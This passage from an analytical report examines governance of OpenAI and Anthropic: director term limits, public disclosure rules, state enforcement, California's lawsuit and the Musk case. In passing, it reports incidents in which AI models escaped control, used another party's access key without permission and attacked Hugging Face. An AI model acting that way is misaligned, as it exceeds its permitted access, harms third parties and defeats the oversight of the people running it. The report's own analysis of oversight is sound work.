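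Term limits also have drawbacks. Grant Thornton's *5 reasons that healthy boards need term limits* acknowledges that boards may lose expertise and useful contacts, and that they must keep recruiting and training new members. At an AI lab, the lost knowledge could include which managers answer questions candidly and which kinds of test results have proved misleading. New members would have to rebuild that knowledge, while management would keep its own.

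Replacements may be scarce too. BoardSource makes an exception for family foundations, which may have few suitable candidates. AI labs can recruit from anywhere, but they need people who understand the technology, don't work for a competitor and have time for the job. A term limit might have done more harm than good if it had forced out another of Anthropic's trustees when the Trust was already short of them.

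A long-serving chief executive creates a more serious problem. If directors leave at even intervals under a limit of L years, then after a chief executive has been in office for t years, about t/L of the outside directors are co-opted, meaning they joined after the chief executive took office. After L years, all of them are. With a limit of two three-year terms, a chief executive in their seventh year would always have been in office longer than every outside director.

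Altman became chief executive in 2019, so OpenAI has already reached that point. A six-year limit would have removed D'Angelo in April 2024, five months after he voted to dismiss Altman, and an eight-year limit would have removed him in April 2026. His stake in Cerebras is a fair reason to question his independence, but he is also the only outside director who knows first-hand why the old board stopped trusting Altman.

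Coles and colleagues' research is therefore a poor argument for term limits. Faster turnover produces more co-opted directors unless the chief executive changes as well. Term limits make much more sense if outside bodies nominate the replacements, who would then owe less to the people already there.

### Several short terms or one long one

Short renewable terms let a board quickly correct a bad appointment, which is valuable when directors are choosing someone they barely know for an unusual job. The drawback is that good directors also have to keep their colleagues happy to be reappointed.

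A long single term removes most of the pressure of seeking reappointment, because a director has no renewal to lose. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board, for example, serve non-renewable eight-year terms. Governments want central bankers to make unpopular decisions about interest rates without fearing for their jobs. Directors who may have to stop the release of a very profitable model need similar protection.

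A single term would not protect OpenAI's directors if their colleagues could still remove them at any time without giving a reason, as the 2017 bylaws allow. It would need a rule that permits removal only for reasons such as misconduct, incapacity or a serious conflict of interest. Even then, directors near the end of their terms might start to think about their next job. A waiting period before they could join the lab would help, as it would for Anthropic's trustees.

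The main danger of a long term is that a bad choice lasts a long time. A trial year could help, although directors would again have reason to fear their colleagues during that year. Eight or nine years seems reasonable for Foundation-only directors, who most need independence from OpenAI Group. It gives them time to learn the job and use what they have learned. Five or six years might be enough for Anthropic's trustees, whose main task is to choose directors.

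OpenAI would have to introduce any limit gradually. Six of the Foundation's 11 directors joined between November 2023 and January 2025, so a six-year limit counted from their arrival would remove a majority of the board in the 14 months from November 2029. The United States Senate faced a similar problem when it first met in 1789, because all its members were new but only a third of their terms were supposed to end every two years. The senators drew lots to decide who would serve two, four or six years.

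## What the public is told about boards, and what it should be told

Term limits and outside nominations would change who sits on a board, but the public would still need a way to judge what directors do. So far, people have learned about OpenAI's and Anthropic's boards from tax returns, stock market filings and company announcements, and a surprising amount from lawsuits.

A board can disclose its rules (bylaws, charters and trust agreements), its people (who they are, who pays them and what else they own), its decisions (votes, delays and recusals), and its reasons for appointing someone or letting them go. American law requires quite a lot of disclosure about people, some about rules, and very little about decisions or reasons. These requirements suit AI labs poorly, because the public can't tell from a list of directors whether they have ever refused to release a model.

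### What a charity has to publish

Most American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. They must give copies of their last three returns and their application for tax exemption to anyone who asks.

The form requires a charity to list everyone who served as a director during the year and what they were paid by the charity and by related organisations. The charity must also report how many directors could vote, how many were independent, any business or family ties among them, its loans to them and contracts with them, and significant changes to its bylaws. It must say whether it has a conflict of interest policy and keeps minutes, but it doesn't have to attach either. It must also say whether and how it makes its governing documents available to the public, and it can lawfully answer that it doesn't.

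The OpenAI Foundation files this form because it still counts as a public charity, for reasons Aprill sets out in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* A private foundation files a different return, which reveals its major donors, and faces stricter rules on dealings with insiders.

Returns also arrive many months after the year they cover. A charity can take until mid-November to file for the previous calendar year, and Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025. The three directors who joined the Foundation in 2026 may not appear on a return until November 2027.

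### What OpenAI's returns show

The *New York Times* obtained the Foundation's tax return for 2025 and reported on it in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the main figures. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI's business and rights to a further $26.8 billion of shares. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

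A year earlier the charity had reported total assets of $14.7 million, though it controlled a business that investors valued at $157 billion. The restructuring turned its claim on that business into shares with a market value. Its wealth on paper grew more than 11,000 times, while its control over the company did not grow and may have weakened. The size of that wealth therefore doesn't show how well the charity supervises OpenAI.

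The quoted coverage discusses money but not directors. The form's questions about directors hardly change from year to year, so the 2024 answers indicate what readers can and can't learn from the newer return. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the charity reported nine voting directors and counted eight as independent.

OpenAI's charity did not pay its directors. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which summarises the charity's returns since 2016, shows that related organisations, presumably OpenAI's operating companies, paid them. D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Taylor each received $140,000, and Summers received $143,702. The other outside directors all joined during the year and received less. Zico Kolter, who joined in August, received the least, $53,494. None of the outside directors had received anything in 2023.

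These fees are modest for a demanding job. Outside directors at the largest listed companies typically get more than $300,000 a year, much of it in shares. The source of the money is a bigger concern, since directors who supervise a business on a charity's behalf shouldn't depend on that business for their fees. If the arrangement continued after the restructuring, the 2025 return should show it. The Foundation could now easily pay its own directors, and the obvious ones to start with are Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at OpenAI Group.

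The return is much less informative about conflicts of interest. For 2024, OpenAI answered "no" to every question about loans, grants and business deals between the charity and its directors or their companies. These answers may be accurate, because the questions cover only the charity's own dealings, and by then OpenAI's business was signing nearly all the contracts. The form also counts a company as an insider's only if insiders control more than 35% of it. The 2025 return could therefore omit the $20 billion Cerebras contract without breaking any rule. ProPublica's summaries flag conflict-of-interest transactions in 2016 and 2017, when the research still took place inside the charity, and none since.

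The count of independent directors is also supposed to reflect their dealings with related organisations. But the public sees only the total, not which directors were counted or why. The tax definition of independence also differs from the one in California's memorandum. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that the tax forms were poorly suited to showing what OpenAI does and how far it serves the mission.

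Even so, patient readers can find important information in these annual returns. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a scholar of nonprofit accountability noticed the deletion by reading the 2024 return, after most of the press had missed it. OpenAI had to restate its mission because the form requires it every year.

### What a stock market listing adds

A listed company in the United States has to file its charter and bylaws, and each year it names the directors it considers independent and reports their pay and shareholdings. It must also identify any director who attended fewer than three-quarters of the board's meetings, which no charity has to do.

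When a director joins or leaves, the company normally has four business days to announce it. If somebody chose the new director under a private arrangement, the announcement must describe that arrangement. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company, the company must explain the disagreement and publish any letter the director sends about it. If this rule had covered OpenAI in 2023, the public would have learned within days that three directors had left.

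Listed companies must also disclose deals worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. This rule goes further than Form 990 but also has a gap. Directors and other insiders who together own less than 10% of a supplier, and have no role there beyond a board seat, generally don't count as having a material interest, even if the supplier is so valuable that their small stake is worth a lot of money.

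| What outsiders want to know | From a charity's Form 990 | From a listed company |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Significant changes, but not the full text | Charter and bylaws in full |
| People | Names, pay and deals with the charity, up to 11 months after the year ends | Names, pay, shareholdings, independence and larger deals |
| Decisions | Almost nothing | Results of shareholder votes, but not of most board votes |
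| Reasons | Nothing | Disagreements that lead a director to resign |

Anthropic has had to follow these rules since it listed in November 2026. They cover its directors, but not the trustees who elect most of them. If a trustee resigned in protest, Anthropic would have no specific duty to report it, though it would have to report a director's resignation.

At OpenAI the rules would apply to OpenAI Group, so they would not cover the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but had not settled on a date, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026). A draft registration statement normally describes a company's board and its rules, so OpenAI has probably already written down much of what its critics are asking for. It does not have to publish the draft until shortly before it starts marketing the shares.

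### OpenAI's governing documents

For several years OpenAI told the IRS that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict of interest policy on request. *Wired* asked for them, and reported in January 2024 that OpenAI had refused to provide anything except a limited financial statement. A spokesperson said the company had stopped giving out its other internal documents in 2022, in line with industry practice.

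That is a weak reason for a charity. Most technology companies don't publish their bylaws before they go public, but they don't claim to act for all of humanity, and OpenAI had made the offer voluntarily. The refusal looked worse because it came two months after the board had dismissed Altman and then collapsed. The bylaws would have helped outsiders understand how four people had been able to dismiss him.

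Some documents have become public in other ways. Besides the early bylaws, California's charity registry holds OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) cite. OpenAI also gave the Associated Press its 2016 application for tax exemption, as the law requires. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* reports that OpenAI told the IRS in the application that it had no plans to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies. A lawyer who advises nonprofits said this was fine, because plans can change and OpenAI had reported the changes on its later returns.

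The fullest public account of the current rules is the memorandum that OpenAI signed with California. It resulted from an investigation that lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation is also public because it is filed with Delaware. The OpenAI Foundation's current bylaws are harder to find. On 1 October 2026, the Foundation's home page linked to its grant programmes and news, but not to its bylaws, tax returns or minutes.

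The most important gaps in the public record are still the documents that define the safety committee's powers and, as of early October 2026, Anthropic's trust agreement.

### The annual mission report

Under the 2025 agreements, OpenAI Group must publish a report every year on its progress toward the mission. Delaware law alone requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its shareholders, and only once every two years. In both cases, the directors have a lot of freedom to decide what to include.

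Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that the first report was due soon, because OpenAI had completed the restructuring in October 2025. By 4 December 2026 no report had come to public attention. OpenAI may have published one quietly, or may think it has more time, so it would be premature to call this a breach. But the report is meant to inform the public, and it can't do that if hardly anyone knows whether it exists.

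The campaigners listed eight topics for the report to cover. Most concern the Safety and Security Committee and the overlap between the two boards. Another is the "stop-and-assist" promise in OpenAI's charter, to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The campaigners want to know whether OpenAI still stands by this promise and how it would carry it out. Without the report, outsiders have to piece together information from other sources.

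| Topic | What outsiders knew by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No public definition |
| How the committee has used its authority | Two formal requests for delay, from Kolter's testimony; no models or dates |
| The committee's staff and money | No figures |
| How the committee learned of incidents | It oversaw the Hugging Face review; nothing public about earlier warnings |
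| How directors handle divided loyalties | They must take annual training; no public examples of conflicts |
| The stop-and-assist promise | No public plan for carrying it out |
| What a listing would do to the Foundation's control | No public commitment about the terms |
| Which directors are independent, and why | A total for 2024 on the tax return; no names or reasons |

The most useful answer in the table came out in a competitor's lawsuit, although OpenAI could have published it. The campaigners also asked for figures on the committee's resources, so that readers could compare years. Figures would make it harder for OpenAI to satisfy the requirement with a few paragraphs about its commitment to safety.

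In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking another promise to publish. It said the company had not released risk assessments it had committed to releasing, including on the danger of losing control of its models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Although this is only an accusation, it is a reason to put deadlines and required contents in writing.

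### The case against telling the public more

Directors need to be able to say foolish things in meetings. A director who isn't sure whether a test result is alarming should ask, even if the question sounds naive or insults the executive who ran the test. If the public could read a transcript the next day, directors would be more guarded and might move the real discussion to private phone calls.

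The Federal Reserve offers some evidence of how disclosure changes discussions. In 1993 the members of its rate-setting committee learned that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings. The economists Hansen, McMahon and Prat later found that less experienced members then prepared more thoroughly but also became more reluctant to depart from the consensus. On balance, the researchers thought the better preparation mattered more. The Fed publishes transcripts after about five years, and Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, worked under that system for eight years as chair.

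An AI lab can publish what its board decided, with a short reason, and keep the discussion private. This probably wouldn't make directors much less candid, since they know that employees will hear about an important decision anyway.

Security is a better reason for keeping some things secret. An account of why the committee delayed a model could tell hackers what the model can do or which safeguard failed. That justifies delaying the account and editing it carefully, but not withholding it altogether. In September 2026 OpenAI published accounts of six incidents in which its models had misbehaved. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that it also promised to publish such incidents quickly, even before fully fixing the problem. If OpenAI can safely describe a model that used someone else's access key without permission, it can probably reveal that a committee asked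 for another two weeks of testing. Its agreements with outside assessors also provide for "responsible disclosure periods", which are waiting times before publication. These could work equally well for board decisions.

Lawyers have some reason to worry about lawsuits. The California Attorney General's November 2026 complaint alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Fear of lawsuits may also be one reason the WilmerHale report remains unpublished. But a complaint about false assurances is an argument for accuracy, and silence protects a company less than it appears to. The OpenAI Report Card notes that directors' outside stakes came out in Musk's lawsuit anyway. OpenAI then had to explain them during a hostile case, when it could have disclosed them earlier on its own terms.

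A more serious objection is that individual directors could come under pressure. A director known to have blocked a popular model could face angry employees, investors and strangers online, and might lose colleagues' support for another term.

Publishing the vote totals without names would remove most of this danger. A director who wanted the public to know about a dissent could ask the board to attach a short statement.

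Some information is too sensitive to publish even in summary, but a board could report it confidentially to a regulator. California already makes large AI developers report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. But a regulator may be too busy to read the reports, or may use them in court. OpenAI would hesitate to send candid accounts of its mistakes to an attorney general who is suing it. American aviation partly solves this problem by letting pilots report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish them. A similar arrangement for AI labs would have to exclude serious or deliberate wrongdoing, or companies could use it to escape responsibility.

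### A minimum procedure

The steps below combine the requests in Not For Private Gain, rules that listed companies already follow, and a waiting period like the one in OpenAI's agreements with its assessors. The board's discussions would stay private.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all current governing documents, including those that define committees' and trustees' powers | Partly: the memorandum and OpenAI Group's certificate are public, but not the safety committee's resolution or contract | Partly: the listing required its charter and bylaws; the trust agreement was private in early October 2026 |
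| Publish each member's pay, who pays it, relevant outside interests, and the reasons for calling them independent | Partly: pay appears late, on the tax return | Mostly for directors; no equivalent duty for trustees |
| Announce arrivals and departures within four business days, with reasons | Partly: it announces appointments, but has no such deadline | Mostly for directors; no equivalent duty for trustees |
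| Publish delays, halts and recusals within six months, without naming how each person voted | No | No |
| Report anything withheld from that list to a regulator in confidence | No general duty; California gets notice of some governance changes | No general duty |
| Publish a yearly report on how the board supervised the company | Required, but none had come to public attention by 4 December 2026 | No equivalent duty to report to the public |

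The first step would take almost no work, because the documents already exist. If a contract contains a real security secret, the company can black out that line and publish the rest.

The list of delays and recusals would be the most valuable addition, and each entry could be short. An entry might state that in March the committee asked for two more weeks of testing on a model's hacking skills, that management agreed, and that one director stayed out of the decision because of an investment. Published six months later, few such entries would help a hacker or embarrass a director. OpenAI could begin by publishing the missing details of the two delays Kolter described.

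## Who can hold the board itself to account

Disclosure matters most to people who can act on what they learn. To sue a board, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular case, and judges dismiss cases without it however good the evidence is. OpenAI says its beneficiaries are all of humanity, but that alone doesn't give anyone standing to sue its directors.

Courts also can't open a case themselves. Once somebody with standing has sued, a judge can block a transaction, order directors to hand over documents or repay money, or, in serious cases, remove them. Judges are much more willing to intervene when directors have taken money or broken a rule than when they have supervised a chief executive badly.

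### What an attorney general can do

Attorneys general have the broadest standing over a charity. They can demand its records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a judge to remove directors. California's powers extend to charities formed in other states if they operate or hold assets in California. In a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation, critics argued that these powers covered OpenAI because it had built up its assets in California and had little contact with Delaware. OpenAI has since signed a memorandum that describes it as one of the charities California supervises.

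California used these powers in December 2024, when a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI to ask what its assets were worth and how it planned to move them out of the charity. CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* (2025) reports that the letter relied on OpenAI's founding documents, which dedicate its assets irrevocably to its charitable purpose. The inquiry helped keep the charity in control of the business.

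The attorneys general of California and Delaware later applied charity law to safety. After the deaths of several young people who had used ChatGPT, they told OpenAI's board that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex (2025). On this view, which no court has ruled on, releasing a dangerous product could breach the charity's purpose as well as consumer law.

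New York's case against the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, shows some of what charity law can do about entrenched leaders. The state's attorney general sued in August 2020 over executives' misuse of the group's money. Three and a half years later, in February 2024, a jury ordered Wayne LaPierre, who had led the NRA for three decades, to repay about $4.4 million. A judge later barred him for ten years from running the group, but refused to dissolve it or appoint an outside monitor. The case concerned private flights and luxury travel, which are far easier for a jury to assess than a decision to release an AI model.

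### Enforcing the 2025 agreements

The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the state several ways to keep watch without suing first.

| Subject | What California gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year; senior people from OpenAI Group every quarter, or more often if needed | No guaranteed meeting with the Safety and Security Committee |
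| Notice | At least 21 days before the Foundation agrees to a change of control of OpenAI Group, a new mission for it, a material cut in Class N rights or a headquarters outside California | Notice, not a veto |
| Experts | The Foundation pays the state's reasonable costs | Only for reviewing changes that require the 21 days' notice |
| Disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | No fixed penalty for a breach |
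| Ending the agreement | Both sides must consent in writing | Either could still refuse to update it |

Three weeks is very little time to examine a deal worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the period doesn't begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. The state can therefore gain time by showing that a notice is incomplete. If the attorney general still objected when the period ended, he would have to persuade a judge to stop the change.

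The limit on paying for experts is harder to justify. The Foundation would pay for California's bankers and lawyers if OpenAI wanted to weaken its Class N stock, but California would have to pay for an engineer to find out when the safety committee learned of an escaped model. The agreement therefore provides the least help with technical questions, where a state law office is least likely to have its own expertise.

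Only California and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum. Campaigners who think OpenAI has broken it, for instance by failing to publish the annual mission report, probably can't sue and would have to convince the attorney general to act.

The memorandum also gives California no power to reject a Foundation director or block a director's removal. The other directors could replace Kolter as chair of the safety committee with someone much less demanding and still comply, provided the new chair had no seat at OpenAI Group. The state is entitled to advance notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not of changes to its membership.

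The state kept a way to reopen the deal. It agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given it accurate information and left out no material facts, and it reserved all its rights. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the agreement because of evidence from Musk's trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

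The coalition was particularly concerned about directors' and executives' shares in Cerebras. It argued, in a passage quoted by ArcaMax, that these holdings triggered section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which covers self-dealing at charities. Under that section, a board can generally protect a deal in which a director has a financial interest by learning of that interest, approving the deal without counting the director's vote, and making a reasonable effort to check that it couldn't get better terms elsewhere.

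Section 5233 would be difficult to apply to the Cerebras contract, because OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation and the contract appears to belong to OpenAI's business rather than to the charity. California would have a better case under the memorandum if there were evidence that OpenAI had hidden important interests during the state's review. Even then, a judge might hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors have since relied on, and might prefer a narrower remedy such as an independent review of the contract.

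### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint also covers up to 100 defendants he has yet to name. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose a flawed environment for testing models it knew were dangerous.

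The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct, such as pollution, that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither is a claim for breach of charitable trust or of the 2025 agreements, and the statutes Bonta cites on the first page are not charity laws. The state could still raise a breach of charity law under the first claim, because "unlawful" practices include violations of other laws.

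Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 or so losses of control counted once against both defendants, the total would be about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts can count many more violations in cases about misleading statements. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for more than 200,000 violations in its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

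Court orders would matter more than the money. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho says in Myrow (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better. He also expects that discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

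Bonta's office and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. The office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, denied stonewalling and said the company had briefed the office several times. He also said the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found.

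No court has tested these allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter but mentions no new step in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

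Bonta's choice of law probably makes the case easier to win. Under charity law he might have had to show that particular directors failed in their duties, whereas he can prove a misleading statement or a nuisance without showing what any director knew. It also means he could have brought much the same case against Anthropic or Google, neither of which has a charity in charge.

The Florida Attorney General's Office named the Foundation in a consumer protection suit in June 2026. Naming the Foundation sets the case apart from an ordinary consumer lawsuit, since a judge could in principle order the charity to supervise its business more closely. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets that California is supposed to protect, while its directors would probably keep their seats.

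### Can a donor enforce the mission?

Donors to American charities usually can't sue over how a charity later spends their money, unless they attached specific conditions to the gift. This is partly why attorneys general are responsible for policing that spending. *Musk v. Altman* tested whether someone who had given OpenAI $38 million and sat on its board could sue instead.

Musk argued that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given the money. The case went to trial on claims of breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and, against Microsoft, aiding and abetting the breach. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he sought $150 billion and Altman's removal. He also wanted the court to undo the 2025 restructuring.

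Musk did not have California's support in his lawsuit against OpenAI. In early 2025 Attorney General Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, arguing that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had stated no claim against him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Musk's former seat on the board did not help much either, because he left in 2018 and a former director generally cannot bring a lawsuit on a charity's behalf.

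On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk sued in August 2024, so the charitable trust claim had to concern harm after August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim harm after August 2022. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft was November 2021.

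Musk said he did not understand the full change until 2023. OpenAI replied that he had known about its plans for years. This was easy to believe because he had offered in early 2018 to take charge of OpenAI himself, either by owning most of a new for-profit arm or by merging the lab into Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", and it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. But time limits protect people who have relied on an existing arrangement, and OpenAI's investors and employees had relied on the new structure for years. These limits work badly for charities when the mission erodes gradually. A donor who sues after the first small change may be unable to show harm, and the deadline may have passed by the time the harm is obvious. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach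 of charitable trust, which is one reason to prefer a public enforcer.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also leaves open whether donors can enforce a charity's purpose. He got further than most donors do, but he lost because he sued too late, so no one had to decide whether OpenAI broke a promise attached to his gifts. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to The Media Line's *Federal Jury Dismisses Elon Musk’s $150 Billion Lawsuit Against OpenAI as Untimely*. Musk's company xAI also had an appeal before that court that summer, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets. If Musk's own appeal addresses only the filing deadlines, it won't settle whether donors can enforce a charity's purpose either.

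### Directors who sue their colleagues

A sitting director has better access to evidence than any donor. Under Delaware law, directors can ask a court to let them inspect corporate records they need for their work. Kolter or Christiano could therefore seek records that the Foundation's other directors didn't want to show them, without first proving wrongdoing.

California also lets directors of a charity sue the majority of its board. In *Holt* (1964), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit by trustees of an osteopathic college against colleagues who wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. In 2023 the same court held that a director who loses their seat after suing can continue the case, so colleagues can't end it by voting the director out.

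Those rulings may not help at OpenAI, because its charity is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's Supreme Court decided in 2008 that being a director of an ordinary company doesn't by itself give someone the right to sue on its behalf. But OpenAI's 2017 bylaws also made its directors members of the charity, and a member may be able to sue where a director can't. A director who planned to sue as a member would have to act quickly, because the majority could remove them first if the old rules on removal still apply.

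Suing colleagues is also miserable, and few directors do it. Calling an attorney general is much easier, and California could help by asking to meet the Foundation-only directors twice a year without anyone from OpenAI Group present.

### Who can enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose

The public can't sue a Delaware public benefit corporation for neglecting its public benefit. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

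At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% of the company would be worth about $17 billion, so hardly anyone outside the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other large investors could sue alone. If OpenAI listed on a stock market, the threshold would fall to $2 million in shares. Anthropic has already listed, and at its offer price of $83 the threshold is about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily meet it, as could a few thousand small shareholders acting together.

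Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. A director meets the balancing requirement by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. Directors who fail this test usually don't have to pay damages themselves, though a judge could still order them to reconsider. Shareholders also rarely have a financial reason to sue a company for pursuing too much profit.

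OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, a stricter duty that replaces the usual balancing. It isn't clear whether the 2% threshold applies to a lawsuit over that duty. The Foundation is the obvious shareholder to bring one, since it has a very large stake and a legal purpose of its own to protect. But nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board they would be voting to sue.

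Shareholders may find it more useful to inspect company records. If they have a proper purpose, they can ask to see certain records, including board minutes and the questionnaires directors complete about their independence. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and companies often insist on confidentiality, but an investor could at least learn how a board decided that its members' outside interests didn't matter.

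### Who can enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's shareholders can sue its directors. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, however, serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries who could sue the trustees for ignoring that purpose. That leaves enforcement to Anthropic itself and the groups of long-standing shareholders that Morley and colleagues describe. As of early October 2026, the trust agreement was private, so outsiders couldn't check how much stock those groups needed.

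This protects investors from trustees who exceed their powers. It is much less useful against trustees who don't use their powers, because Anthropic's managers would have little reason to complain that nobody was challenging them, and shareholders might be happy too. Members of the public have the strongest interest in active trustees, but they have no right to sue.

Anthropic could use the trust agreement to give an outsider, such as a university or a retired judge, the right to see the trustees' records and to ask a court to replace a trustee who had stopped doing the job. This would give the public at least one representative. The power would need to be narrow, or every disagreement over a director might end in court.

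A state attorney general could still sue Anthropic for misleading people about safety, as California has sued OpenAI. But this would not amount to supervising the Trust, because consumer law would probably offer no remedy if the trustees elected weak directors and Anthropic described them accurately.

### Employees

Employees can't sue to enforce either company's mission, but they have more practical power than anyone who can. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, which brought back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Employees might also leave over a dangerous release, but a walkout only works when most of them agree, and many own shares.

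Employees can also tell the authorities what they know. Bonta's office asked people with information about the OpenAI incidents to contact it, and a few engineers who did so could save its lawyers months of arguing over documents. The California law that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. Their company may not punish them for reporting a serious public danger, and they can sue if it does.

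The same law requires a large developer to let these employees report such dangers internally and anonymously, and to pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, the developer is presumably OpenAI Group, so the law may not guarantee that reports reach directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. Quarterly reports could also come too late, since about seven weeks passed between the models' first escape to the internet and the attack on Hugging Face.

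### Are the states a real check?

Critics call state supervision slow, political and understaffed. The record on speed is mixed. California spent about a year and a half on OpenAI's restructuring, and Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing over harm from ChatGPT when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his case. But he sued only four months after the Hugging Face attack and about seven weeks after serving OpenAI with a subpoena. By contrast, Myrow notes that the Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide investigation could take years.

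Lawsuits are slow, and AI companies release new models every few months. By the time a court orders better controls for one generation of agents, the company may have replaced it twice. Attorneys general can ask for an order before the case is decided, but they would need strong evidence of immediate danger.

The worry about politics is also fair, since California elects its attorney general. OpenAI thinks the state has singled it out. Attorney General Bonta knew the problem was wider, because he and other attorneys general wrote to Congress in September about incidents at several labs (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But OpenAI itself called the Hugging Face attack the worst incident it had identified, so the attack is a natural place for a prosecutor to start.

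Politics could just as easily make California too lenient. AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The money has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum contains several lines about jobs and tax revenue, and moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California requires the same advance notice as changing its mission. An official who depends on voters in that economy may find it hard to demand a long pause in development.

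More than one state is watching OpenAI, which reduces both dangers. Delaware has its own agreement with the company, and Myrow reports that 15 other states have told it to preserve its records of the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of states has also accused OpenAI of failing to test and deploy its technology responsibly. If California's next attorney general lost interest, others could continue, although those outside California and Delaware would have less power under charity law.

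The shortage of staff is the hardest problem to dismiss. The complaint lists eight lawyers below Bonta, which is a serious commitment for one case but a small team to face a company of OpenAI's size. Their job is to argue the lawsuit, while supervising a board requires reading its reports and questioning its directors even when nothing is in dispute.

The evidence so far suggests that states are a real check on a board that wants to change its legal structure, and can respond forcefully after a public disaster. They are poorly placed to notice when a board has stopped asking hard questions. To do that, a state would need a few people with technical knowledge and a permanent budget. Fees on national banks fund the federal office that supervises them, and California could seek something similar from OpenAI in a settlement that extends the Foundation's duty to pay for experts so that it also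 covers safety.
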